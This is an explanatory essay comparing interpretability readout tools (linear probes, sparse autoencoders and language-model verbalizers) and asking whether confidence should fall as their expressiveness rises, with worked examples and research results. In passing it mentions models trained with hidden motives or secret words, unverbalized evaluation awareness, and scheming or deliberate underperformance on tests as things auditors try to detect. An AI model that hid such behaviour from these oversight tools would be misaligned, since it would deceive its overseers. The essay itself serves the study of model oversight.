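# Should Confidence in an Interpretability Method Fall as Its Expressiveness Rises?

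## What are probes, sparse dictionaries and verbalizers, and what makes one more expressive?

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants. Engineers choose how such a model learns, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody can understand those numbers just by looking at them. Researchers therefore build readout methods, which turn a model's internal state into something a person can use, such as a score, a list of concepts or a paragraph of English. One motive is safety, because a model may carry information that never appears in its output, for instance that a conversation looks like a test, and an auditor would want to know.

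These tools differ greatly in expressiveness. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations of the model being studied (the target model). A sparse dictionary represents those activations as a short list of learned components. A verbalizer is itself a language model, and it describes the target model's activations in prose.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this starting list the token's embedding. It then passes through a stack of layers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, each layer adds to the list that it receives and leaves the earlier contents in the sum:

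new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position separately. An activation is the resulting vector at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, every activation has 8,192 entries. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so an activation can hold information only about the text up to its own token, though this may well include a prediction of what follows.

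In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They then examined the activation on the line break that follows, which we will call h. At that point, the model had not started the second line. Without intervention, it ends that line with "a starving rabbit".

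### One activation, three tools

To build a linear probe, a researcher first picks a property, say whether the next line will end in "rabbit". The researcher collects activations from many couplets, labels each one yes or no, and fits the weights w and the constant b in this formula:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · h multiplies each entry of the activation by its own weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, so that p works as a probability. For a Llama-3.3-70B activation, the whole probe has 8,193 adjustable numbers. It outputs a single score for a single property, which somebody had to think of beforehand.

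A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual kind of sparse dictionary, removes the need to choose. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) sets out its operation in three steps:

1. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, a = E(h).
2. A cutoff keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a sparse code c.
3. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of the activation, ĥ = D(c), by adding up k learned directions, each multiplied by its strength in the code.

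In the common design, each number in a comes from a weighted sum of the entries of h, as in a probe, but no person chose what it should detect. Training on a large corpus makes ĥ resemble h. Some SAEs replace the hard cutoff with a penalty and are trained to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁. The first term measures the rebuilding error, ‖c‖₁ adds up the strengths, and λ sets how much that sum counts relative to the error.

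Researchers call the learned directions features, and they hope that each one corresponds to a single concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a public set of such dictionaries, comes with a description that presents a feature as a detector for one concept and uses "I like cats" as a sample input. But the raw output of an SAE looks more like "feature 20,417, strength 3.2", which a person can't interpret until the feature has a label. In a separate step, a language model typically receives texts on which the feature was active and proposes a phrase that covers them.

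A verbalizer turns an activation directly into prose. The one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation h, scaled by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding, and the verbalizer then generates up to about 500 tokens of text. Generation involves chance, so a second run on the same activation can give a different description. For the line break in the couplet, the descriptions mentioned playful verse that would probably end on a rabbit. They also referred to earlier text that did not exist, such as "Here is a verse that's short and sweet".

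This verbalizer is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA) because it is trained with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. Another kind, the activation oracle, answers the user's questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) add the activation to the placeholder's vector at an early layer instead of replacing the placeholder's embedding with it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists other variants, including some that use an off-the-shelf language model with no extra training.

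### Four parts of expressiveness

A verbalizer can fairly be called "more expressive" than a probe, but the term covers four separate things: the functions the tool can compute, the range of statements it can output, the knowledge stored in it, and the amount of activation data it takes in. The table gives the typical case for each tool, with the SAE before and after labeling.

| | Linear probe | SAE, unlabeled | SAE, labeled | Verbalizer |
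|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | One weighted sum and a sigmoid | Many weighted sums and a cutoff | The same, plus whatever the labeler computed | Those of a full language model |
| Statements | A score for one chosen property | Strengths of numbered features | Phrases from a fixed list | Free text |
| Stored knowledge | Labeled examples | Regularities in many activations | The same, plus the labeler's general knowledge | General knowledge of a language model |
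| Activation data | Usually one activation | Usually one activation | Usually one activation | One (NLA) or many (oracle) |

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation, which limits the functions it can compute. Suppose one direction in the activation represents whether the text is verse, and another represents whether it mentions an animal. A weighted sum can detect either property, or both together, but it cannot detect that exactly one holds, because weights that raise the score for each property alone must raise it further when both occur. A probe with an additional nonlinear layer can detect this. Its output is still one number, so a probe can gain computing power without widening the range of statements it can output. The verbalizer is at the high end of computing power. *NLA Models*, a collection by kitft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a verbalizer for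 layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B with about 71 billion parameters, compared with 8,193 for the linear probe.

An SAE with 65,536 features, of which 50 are active at a time, has roughly 10^176 possible sets of active features, but they all come from a fixed list. If training produced no feature for a planned rhyme, no entry in the list names one. Free text has no such list, but a user can impose one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an activation oracle whether a model took itself to be in evaluation or in deployment. One version restricted the answer to those two words and compared the oracle's scores for each. This reduces the output to about what a probe provides, though a whole language model still computes it.

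Verbalizers differ most sharply from the other methods in their stored knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with a target model that processes a text about a person named Alice and a verbalizer that must name her country of origin. The activation may contain the country because the target model retrieved it, or it may contain only the name, with the verbalizer filling in the country from its own training. The verbalizer can give exactly the same answer in both cases. A probe has no stored facts about Alice, although its labels reflect what the researcher knew when assigning them.

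Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of activation data in *Building Better Activation Oracles* by giving the same oracle different amounts of it. They asked the oracle why the open model Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it received the activations of the last 50 tokens. In a separate comparison, oracles that received activations from five neighboring layers also did better than oracles that received them from one. Probes can use more activation data too, since a researcher can average activations over many tokens and fit a probe to the result. An NLA, despite its size, works from a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes it less able to draw inferences of its own, because it lacks the surrounding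 text. A tool can therefore rank lowest on activation data even if it ranks highest on the other three parts of expressiveness.

People tend to group SAEs with the simple tools, which is fair for the encoder, but the labels come from a language model and draw on its computing power and background knowledge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which one language model wrote a label for each feature and another used the label to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The score is the chance of ranking an activating text above a non-activating one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the top-ranked features of an SAE on the small model Pythia-1.4B, the average score was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model made the predictions, and 0.669 when they swapped roles, with the SAE unchanged. The swap changed both the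 label writer and the predictor, so the scores don't show which one made the difference, and with a modified SAE the two scores were close, at 0.732 and 0.743. Still, part of what a user takes to be a finding about the SAE can come from the language models used to label and test it.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a labeler that receives an SAE feature's direction inside a language model, with a prompt that ends "The target concept is:". This labeler is itself a verbalizer, so SAEs and verbalizers are not cleanly separate. They still differ in that each SAE label stays fixed, so anyone can test it on new texts before relying on it, whereas a verbalizer writes a new statement for every activation.

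### What a statement is about, and how it can be wrong

In the couplet example, if a tool outputs "rabbit", that word could describe the input text, the information in the activation, or what the model goes on to do with that information.

Anyone with the prompt can easily check statements about the input text. For example, "The line mentions a carrot" is true, but the reference to a short, sweet verse is false.

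A statement about the activation goes further than one about the prompt. The word "rabbit" does not occur in the prompt, so if the activation encodes it, the target model added it. Researchers care most about what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which a person can obtain from a model's internals but not from its inputs or outputs. But many English speakers would guess "rabbit" from a carrot and a rhyme with "grab it", and so might a verbalizer that had only recovered the line from the activation. Bauer and colleagues use the term text inversion for this shortcut, in which the tool reconstructs the input and answers from the reconstruction. A description that mentions a rabbit could therefore be about either the prompt or the activation. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers one check, which compares a probe on the model's internal state with a second probe on the prompt tokens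 alone. If the second does equally well, surface features of the text were enough, and the first probe's success is no evidence that the model added anything.

Whether the model uses what the activation holds is a further matter. Barez and colleagues stress that an activation can contain leftovers that no later layer draws on, so accurate decoding says nothing about use. Testing for use takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, for example, a researcher deletes the component of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

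h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the model carry on from h̃. If its behavior changes, that is evidence that the deleted information contributed, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. If nothing changes, not much follows, since the model may hold the same information in a second place.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on the couplet differently, by editing the verbalizer's description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted related words to match, and had the second model convert the original and edited descriptions into activations. Then they added the difference to the target model's activation at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the endings in "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common replacements, although the steering worked only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the planned rhyme affected the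 output. But as they acknowledge, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have promoted that word.

A statement is faithful if it is true of what the target model represents or computes, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to a person. A plausible statement may not be faithful. (Barez and colleagues also use a narrower measure, attribution faithfulness, for whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it.) A true statement about the prompt may be worthless as a description of the model. This complicates measurement, because claims are easiest to check against the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their study of false claims in NLA descriptions covers only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's thinking.

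A false positive is a report of something that is not there. Researchers call a verbalizer's false positive a confabulation when it is fluent and specific. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there. It is harder to notice because the tool also reports nothing when the information is absent.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) report a clear case of the second error in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. In the condition with the largest effect, an activation oracle trained on the original model named the secret word from the copies' activations 94% of the time, while oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word named it 35% of the time. The information was evidently in the activations, since the first oracle could extract it. Linear probes could even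 detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it.

Coverage is the share of what the target model represents that a method can reveal. Nobody has a complete list of what a real model represents, so researchers plant something known, as Bersia and Gaintseva did, and count how often a tool finds it. High faithfulness doesn't guarantee high coverage. For example, a "rabbit" probe that never errs would be perfectly faithful but would cover only one fact out of an unknown and presumably vast number.

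The LessWrong essay *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* proposes that trust in an interpretability tool should be roughly inversely proportional to its complexity, and describes NLAs as trading trustworthiness for expressivity. It is unsettled whether confidence in a method's statements should fall as its expressiveness rises. If it should, it matters which part of expressiveness is responsible (computing power, range of statements, stored knowledge or quantity of activation data) and whether confidence should fall equally for statements about the text, the activation and the model's later behavior. It also matters how much coverage an auditor would lose by using only the simpler tools.

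## Why would a more expressive reader deserve less trust?

Suppose a prompt mentions the numbers 17 and 26. An auditor gives the target model's activations to an activation oracle, asks for the product of the two numbers and receives the correct answer, 442. The target model may have multiplied them, or it may only have stored both numbers and the oracle did the multiplication, much as the verbalizer in the Alice example could fill in a country. A linear probe can't multiply two stored numbers, so if a probe could recover products like this one from the activations, the activations probably already contained them.

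The argument for distrusting expressive methods generalizes from cases like this:

1. The output of a readout method depends on the activation and also on the method's own computation and stored knowledge.
2. A more expressive method can work out more answers that the target model never computed.
3. A correct answer from such a method is therefore weaker evidence that the target model computed it.
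4. On the questions that matter most to an auditor, nobody has the true answer to compare with.
5. So the more expressive a method is, the less an auditor should trust it.

The same reasoning applies to false statements. A method that can itself supply a correct product can also supply a wrong one, or a line of verse that wasn't in the prompt.

### The proposal and its concession

A 2026 LessWrong essay, written in response to the NLA work that Anthropic published in May of that year, argues that trust in a method should be roughly inverse to its complexity. Its author points out that an NLA is as opaque as the model it describes, so nobody can look inside to see why it went wrong. An NLA also has more ways to go wrong than a probe. For instance, somebody has to choose the layer, and each choice requires an expensive training run. An NLA at an unsuitable layer failed to reveal the hidden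 motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a test model, known as a model organism. The essay recommends mildly preferring simple solutions, using complex ones where the simple ones fall short, and trusting the complex ones less.

The author means the inverse proportion loosely. The verbalizer for Llama-3.3-70B has nearly nine million times as many adjustable numbers as a linear probe on the same model, but it surely doesn't deserve a nine-millionth of the trust. The author also concedes, in a parenthesis, that validation is the variable that really matters, which changes the claim a good deal. People trust AlphaFold, a very complex system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its predictions have held up. Complexity stands in for validation only when a question has no ground truth, so the proposal is a rule for cases that nobody can check. The author thinks the questions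 with the highest stakes, such as whether a model is scheming, are currently of this kind.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar worry about their own method. They describe the verbalizer as a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and they are most concerned that it could draw its own inferences and describe structure that isn't there. They write that SAEs and probes are simple linear operations that "presumably have less capacity to hallucinate", which they infer from how the tools work rather than from a comparison of error rates. But they also note that verbalizers may be able to read information that an activation stores nonlinearly and that probes and SAEs may miss.

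### What processing can and cannot add

Information theory seems at first to rule the worry out. Let T be a property of the text, such as whether a certain word is a noun or a verb, and let R be the activation. The entropy H(T) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about T before seeing R. H(T | R) measures the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

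The data processing inequality then holds for any function c:

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Processing an activation can't increase the information it carries about T. This data processing inequality holds even when the processing involves randomness, so it applies to verbalizers.

The inequality limits information, but it doesn't prevent confabulation or good guesses. An NLA can still invent a line of verse, because a description can be long and specific without carrying much information. A tool can also give correct answers that carry none. If 95% of an auditor's prompts are in English, a tool that always answers "English" is right 95% of the time, but its answers have zero mutual information with the language of the prompt.

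Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this framework to attack the preference for simple probes. In their view, researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, so a researcher trains a probe q and measures its average error on new examples as a cross-entropy, H_q(T | R). This splits into two parts:

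H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + (average gap between q's probabilities and the true ones)

The gap between a probe's error and the true remaining uncertainty, called the KL divergence, is never negative. Sampling error aside, the probe's error can therefore only overstate that uncertainty, and H(T) − H_q(T | R) can only understate the information in the activation. A better probe has a smaller gap and gives a closer estimate. On this view, a weak probe's lower estimate is no more trustworthy than a strong probe's higher one.

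In their English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe they could train on vectors from BERT, an early language model from Google, reduced this to 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues were answering John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who had proposed control tasks (tasks with random labels that a probe can solve only by its own learning). Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because the two are the same in terms of mutual information. They preferred controls that change the representation, not the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, also from 2020, reports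 that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are randomized. This leaves less to dispute about how to run a control, but the disagreement over what a probe's success means remains.

If different texts always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from its activations. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about any property of the text as the text itself does. This would be true even of an untrained network with random weights, provided that its activations were all distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that a perfect probe provides "insights about language and not about the actual representations".

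I think that this concession matters more for verbalizers than the advice to use strong probes does.

The advice is sound for someone who wants to know how much information an activation carries. But we already know, without a probe, that the activation carries all the information about any property of the prompt. In this sense, an activation that contains 17 and 26 also contains their product, 442.

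Researchers usually want to know whether the model has put the information into a form that is easy to use. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction. They grant that simple probes may reveal it, and they recommend that the field study it instead of arguing about the size of probes. Their comparison of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, shows why. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they can't carry less information than fastText's. Yet for Turkish parts of speech, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the extraction from a finite training set, which means they were partly measuring ease of extraction even with the strongest probes.

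### Information that a given reader can use

They knew of one possible attempt to define the idea rigorously, which had appeared two months earlier. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are worthless to anyone who can't.

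Their definition therefore includes the limits of whoever does the reading. First choose a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average error that any member of V can achieve when it receives R, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any member can achieve without R. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information.

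The earlier example of verse and animals shows what the definition adds. Let a be 1 if a text is verse and 0 otherwise, let b be 1 if it mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and let all four combinations be equally likely. T is the XOR of a and b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the activation stores only a and b, as separate entries.

A linear probe computes σ(w₁a + w₂b + c). On these four cases, the lowest average error comes from setting both weights to zero and answering 0.5 every time. That leaves one full bit of uncertainty, the same as without the activation, so the usable information is zero. (A cutoff on the score can still sort three of the four cases correctly, so accuracy can look better than this measure.) A network with two hidden units does much better:

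u = max(0, a + b), v = max(0, a + b − 1), s = u − 2v

The score s is 1 when exactly one property holds and 0 otherwise. If the network stretches the score enough before applying the sigmoid, its probabilities get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, and the usable information approaches one bit.

Now suppose that the target model has computed the XOR itself and stored the result as a third entry.

| | Activation stores a and b | Activation also stores the XOR |
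|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable by the small network | About 1 bit | About 1 bit |
| Usable by a linear probe | 0 bits | About 1 bit |

Only the linear probe distinguishes a model that has computed the answer from one that has just stored the information needed to compute it. Its success is evidence that the model computed the answer, because the probe couldn't have computed it from that information.

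The example favors linear probes, though. If the model had stored its answer nonlinearly, the probe would have failed, and an auditor might have concluded that the model never computed it. Linear probes can also do some of the computation themselves. A successful probe for "verse about an animal" doesn't show that the model has that concept, because the probe may have combined separate concepts of verse and animals.

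Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully states that processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information. When the target model computes the XOR, the information a linear probe can use rises from zero to about one bit, while the mutual information does not change.

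Xu and colleagues also give a statistical reason for caution about expressive tools. They prove that an estimate of usable information from N examples will, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, differ from the true value by no more than

4C + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

Here B limits the size of the log-probabilities, and C, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. C is larger for more expressive families, so the same number of examples gives a weaker guarantee. More data solves this problem, since C typically shrinks as 1/√N. But no amount of data of the same kind would show whether the model or the tool computed the XOR in the first column of the table.

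This theory does not fully describe real verbalizers. The definition concerns the best member of a family, and a larger family never leaves more uncertainty than a smaller one it contains. But a verbalizer is one trained network, which may be far from the best in its family. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, oracles missed a secret word that much less powerful linear probes could detect inside those oracles. So a verbalizer's size shows what it might be able to infer, but not what it does infer or can be relied on to find.

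### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interventions such as amnesic probing test what the model does with an activation rather than what a tool can decode from it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sufficiently powerful tool can undermine this evidence too.

They study causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm that a network might be running and tries to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the activations. A function φ, the alignment map, makes the match. The test runs as follows:

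1. Run the network on one input and use φ to convert an activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm.
2. Replace those coordinates with their values from a second input.
3. Convert the result back with the inverse of φ and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

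- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is essentially the one Pimentel and colleagues needed. If an activation identifies its input, an unlimited map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. The third assumption guarantees that some activation will produce whatever output is required. The map can therefore run the algorithm itself while the network appears to run it.

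A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also trained maps of different expressive power. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The networks were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, from a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training.

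Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on models of every size even when the models' weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every step. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. In a separate experiment on a small network that compared numbers for equality, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy when the network's weights were random.

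An untrained network has no method for working out who received the mango, so the map must have supplied one. This directly shows that a powerful tool can succeed without providing evidence about the target model. The result also goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

The maps did fail one test, with low accuracy on sentences whose names differed from those in the training sentences. The earlier scores came from ordinary held-out data, which hadn't exposed this problem. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should play a crucial role in such analyses.

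The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that allowing only linear maps may miss whatever the model encodes nonlinearly, while researchers who allow any map may learn nothing, and there is no principled way to choose a limit in between. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear results in the mango experiment but admit that they can't formally justify this, and they advise deciding case by case.

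The linear restriction is a bigger drawback the more often language models encode things nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which appeared a month later, describes clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using one for a causal variable. This offers users of linear tools some reassurance, but people who search mostly with linear tools would be unlikely to find such a case.

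The result doesn't apply directly to verbalizers. Sutter and colleagues trained each map to agree with an algorithm they had chosen beforehand. This freedom to fit the desired conclusion, combined with the map's expressiveness, made the test meaningless. An NLA is also expressive, but it is trained only to reconstruct the activation, with no hypothesis to confirm.

### Testable claims and simple tools

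A commenter on the LessWrong essay agreed that validation is what matters but didn't think a tool's complexity was a guide to it. The commenter argued that testability depends on the claim rather than the tool, because a simple probe can support a story that nobody can test, while an NLA's description can lead to a prediction that anyone can check.

The commenter's example came from a small transformer that processes text character by character. Each of its attention heads has one set of weights that determines where it looks (QK) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The commenter read the OV weights directly, without an elaborate tool. These weights favored a quotation mark after a quotation mark and a closing bracket after an opening one, so the commenter concluded that the model had learned the grammar of quotations and parentheses. Both conclusions were wrong. On a few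 test sentences, the heads followed whatever had come after earlier occurrences of a character, and looked at the latest bracket without tracking nesting. The commenter adds that these checks were only observations on handwritten prompts, so a stronger test could overturn the new account too.

This is one anecdote about one tiny model, and it concerns weights, not activations. Still, I find the way it went wrong instructive.

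The weights did favor a closing bracket, so the reading was accurate, but the commenter misinterpreted it. Simple tools leave more of the interpretation to people. Someone has to turn a probe's score of 0.97 into a claim about the model, and that person can confabulate too.

Simplicity does not guarantee that a method is trustworthy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want findings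 from any interpretability tool to be tested against explicit alternative explanations and reported with a stated uncertainty.

The commenter also appeals to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress empirically.

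An NLA has already produced a testable claim. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. This finding supports the NLA's description without requiring trust in the verbalizer.

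The commenter concedes that this reply may not cover claims that a model is scheming or deliberately underperforming on a test, because they may yield no prediction that anyone can verify. For those claims, complexity may still have to stand in for a direct check. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how many of an auditor's questions are untestable, and a large untestable question often contains smaller ones that can be tested.

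### Which steps survive

The first two steps of the argument hold. A tool's own computation and knowledge can enter its output, and a more powerful tool can supply more answers that the target model never computed. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models leave little doubt about this.

A more expressive tool gives weaker evidence about what the model computed, but not about what information an activation carries. If a tool predicts a property of new texts from their activations better than base rates allow, the activations carry information about that property, however powerful the tool is.

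The argument for less trust also fails when the tool couldn't have reached the answer without the model. If training gives a model a random six-digit code that it never writes down, the code can't be inferred from an ordinary prompt. A verbalizer that reports the code, however powerful, must have read it from the activation, unless the verbalizer's own weights contain it. That exception applied in one audit, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA as a copy of the model organism under investigation. Its weights therefore carried implicit knowledge of the documents behind the hidden motive.

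Each part of expressiveness therefore affects the evidence differently. Computing power weakens it when a tool could infer the answer from the text alone, and stored knowledge weakens it when the inference also requires facts about the world. Extra activation data gives the tool more of the text to work from. A wide range of possible statements doesn't help the tool infer anything, but it allows more specific errors.

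People can check the answers to many questions, though not all, so the conclusion doesn't apply to tools as a whole. It holds only for a claim about the model's own computation that the tool could have reached on its own and that nobody can test. Such a claim deserves less trust when it comes from a more expressive tool.

This rule covers only positive findings. A linear probe may find nothing because the information is in a form it can't use, so a stronger tool's failure should be better evidence that the information is absent, provided that the tool has found similar things before. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a skeptical position that faithful explanations must become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. Potts takes this as a challenge rather than a reason to give up. But if faithful explanations must become more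 complex, tools limited to simple descriptions will leave out more and more.

How much less we should trust a positive finding depends on how often the tool would have produced the same result on a model that didn't perform the computation in question. Theory doesn't supply that number, but researchers can measure it for probes.

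## How do control tasks show what a probe adds by itself?

One way to measure a probe's own contribution is to make it predict labels that the target model can't have computed, because a researcher drew them at random. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this idea into a standard test. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their scheme has 45 tags, since it separates singular nouns from plural ones, for instance. The probe receives the activation for one word and outputs a tag. The control works as follows:

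1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type), draw one of the 45 tags at random, about as often as it occurs in the real data.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" counts as a past-tense verb.
3. Train one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations.
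4. Score both on sentences kept out of training, and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control task can separate weak probes from strong ones only if each word keeps the same random tag. If every occurrence had a fresh tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences. With a fixed tag, a probe succeeds if it can recognize the word from the activation and has memorized its tag. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest.

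### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Every probe took the output of ELMo's first layer as input.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

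The linear probe and the neural networks are almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%. But the networks learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones, so their accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. The extra tenth of a point may come from the networks' own capacity.

The linear probe's 71.2% is also high for meaningless labels. With 45 tags and 1,024 entries per activation, the probe has about 46,000 weights, enough to attach arbitrary tags to many common words. So even a simple tool contributes some of the accuracy itself, and the control shows roughly how much.

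The pattern was less clear on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, each word type had one fixed target, which was either the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Yet even after tuning for selectivity, the most accurate probe was a network. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and they accept that a researcher may reasonably choose a less selective probe to extract it.

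### Which restrictions helped

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-layer network's selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and its accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%. The smaller network had fewer weights than the ordinary linear probe but learned more of the random tags (80.6% against 71.2%), so the number of weights alone evidently doesn't determine how much a probe can memorize.

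Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary pairings. On the dependency task, using fewer sentences lowered accuracy too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped at the right strength, but nothing indicated in advance what that was.

Dropout, which switches off random entries during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it did little to improve the networks' selectivity. At a typical setting, selectivity for parts of speech fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Stopping training early also had little effect on parts of speech, though it did help the networks on the dependency task. Researchers who had relied on dropout to restrict their probes were probably not getting the effect they intended.

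Selectivity can also complicate a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the raw word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify each word and use its identity to predict the label. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

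### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Selectivity depends heavily on the probe's settings, so researchers have to search for good ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much work it takes to extract a property, along with the final accuracy.

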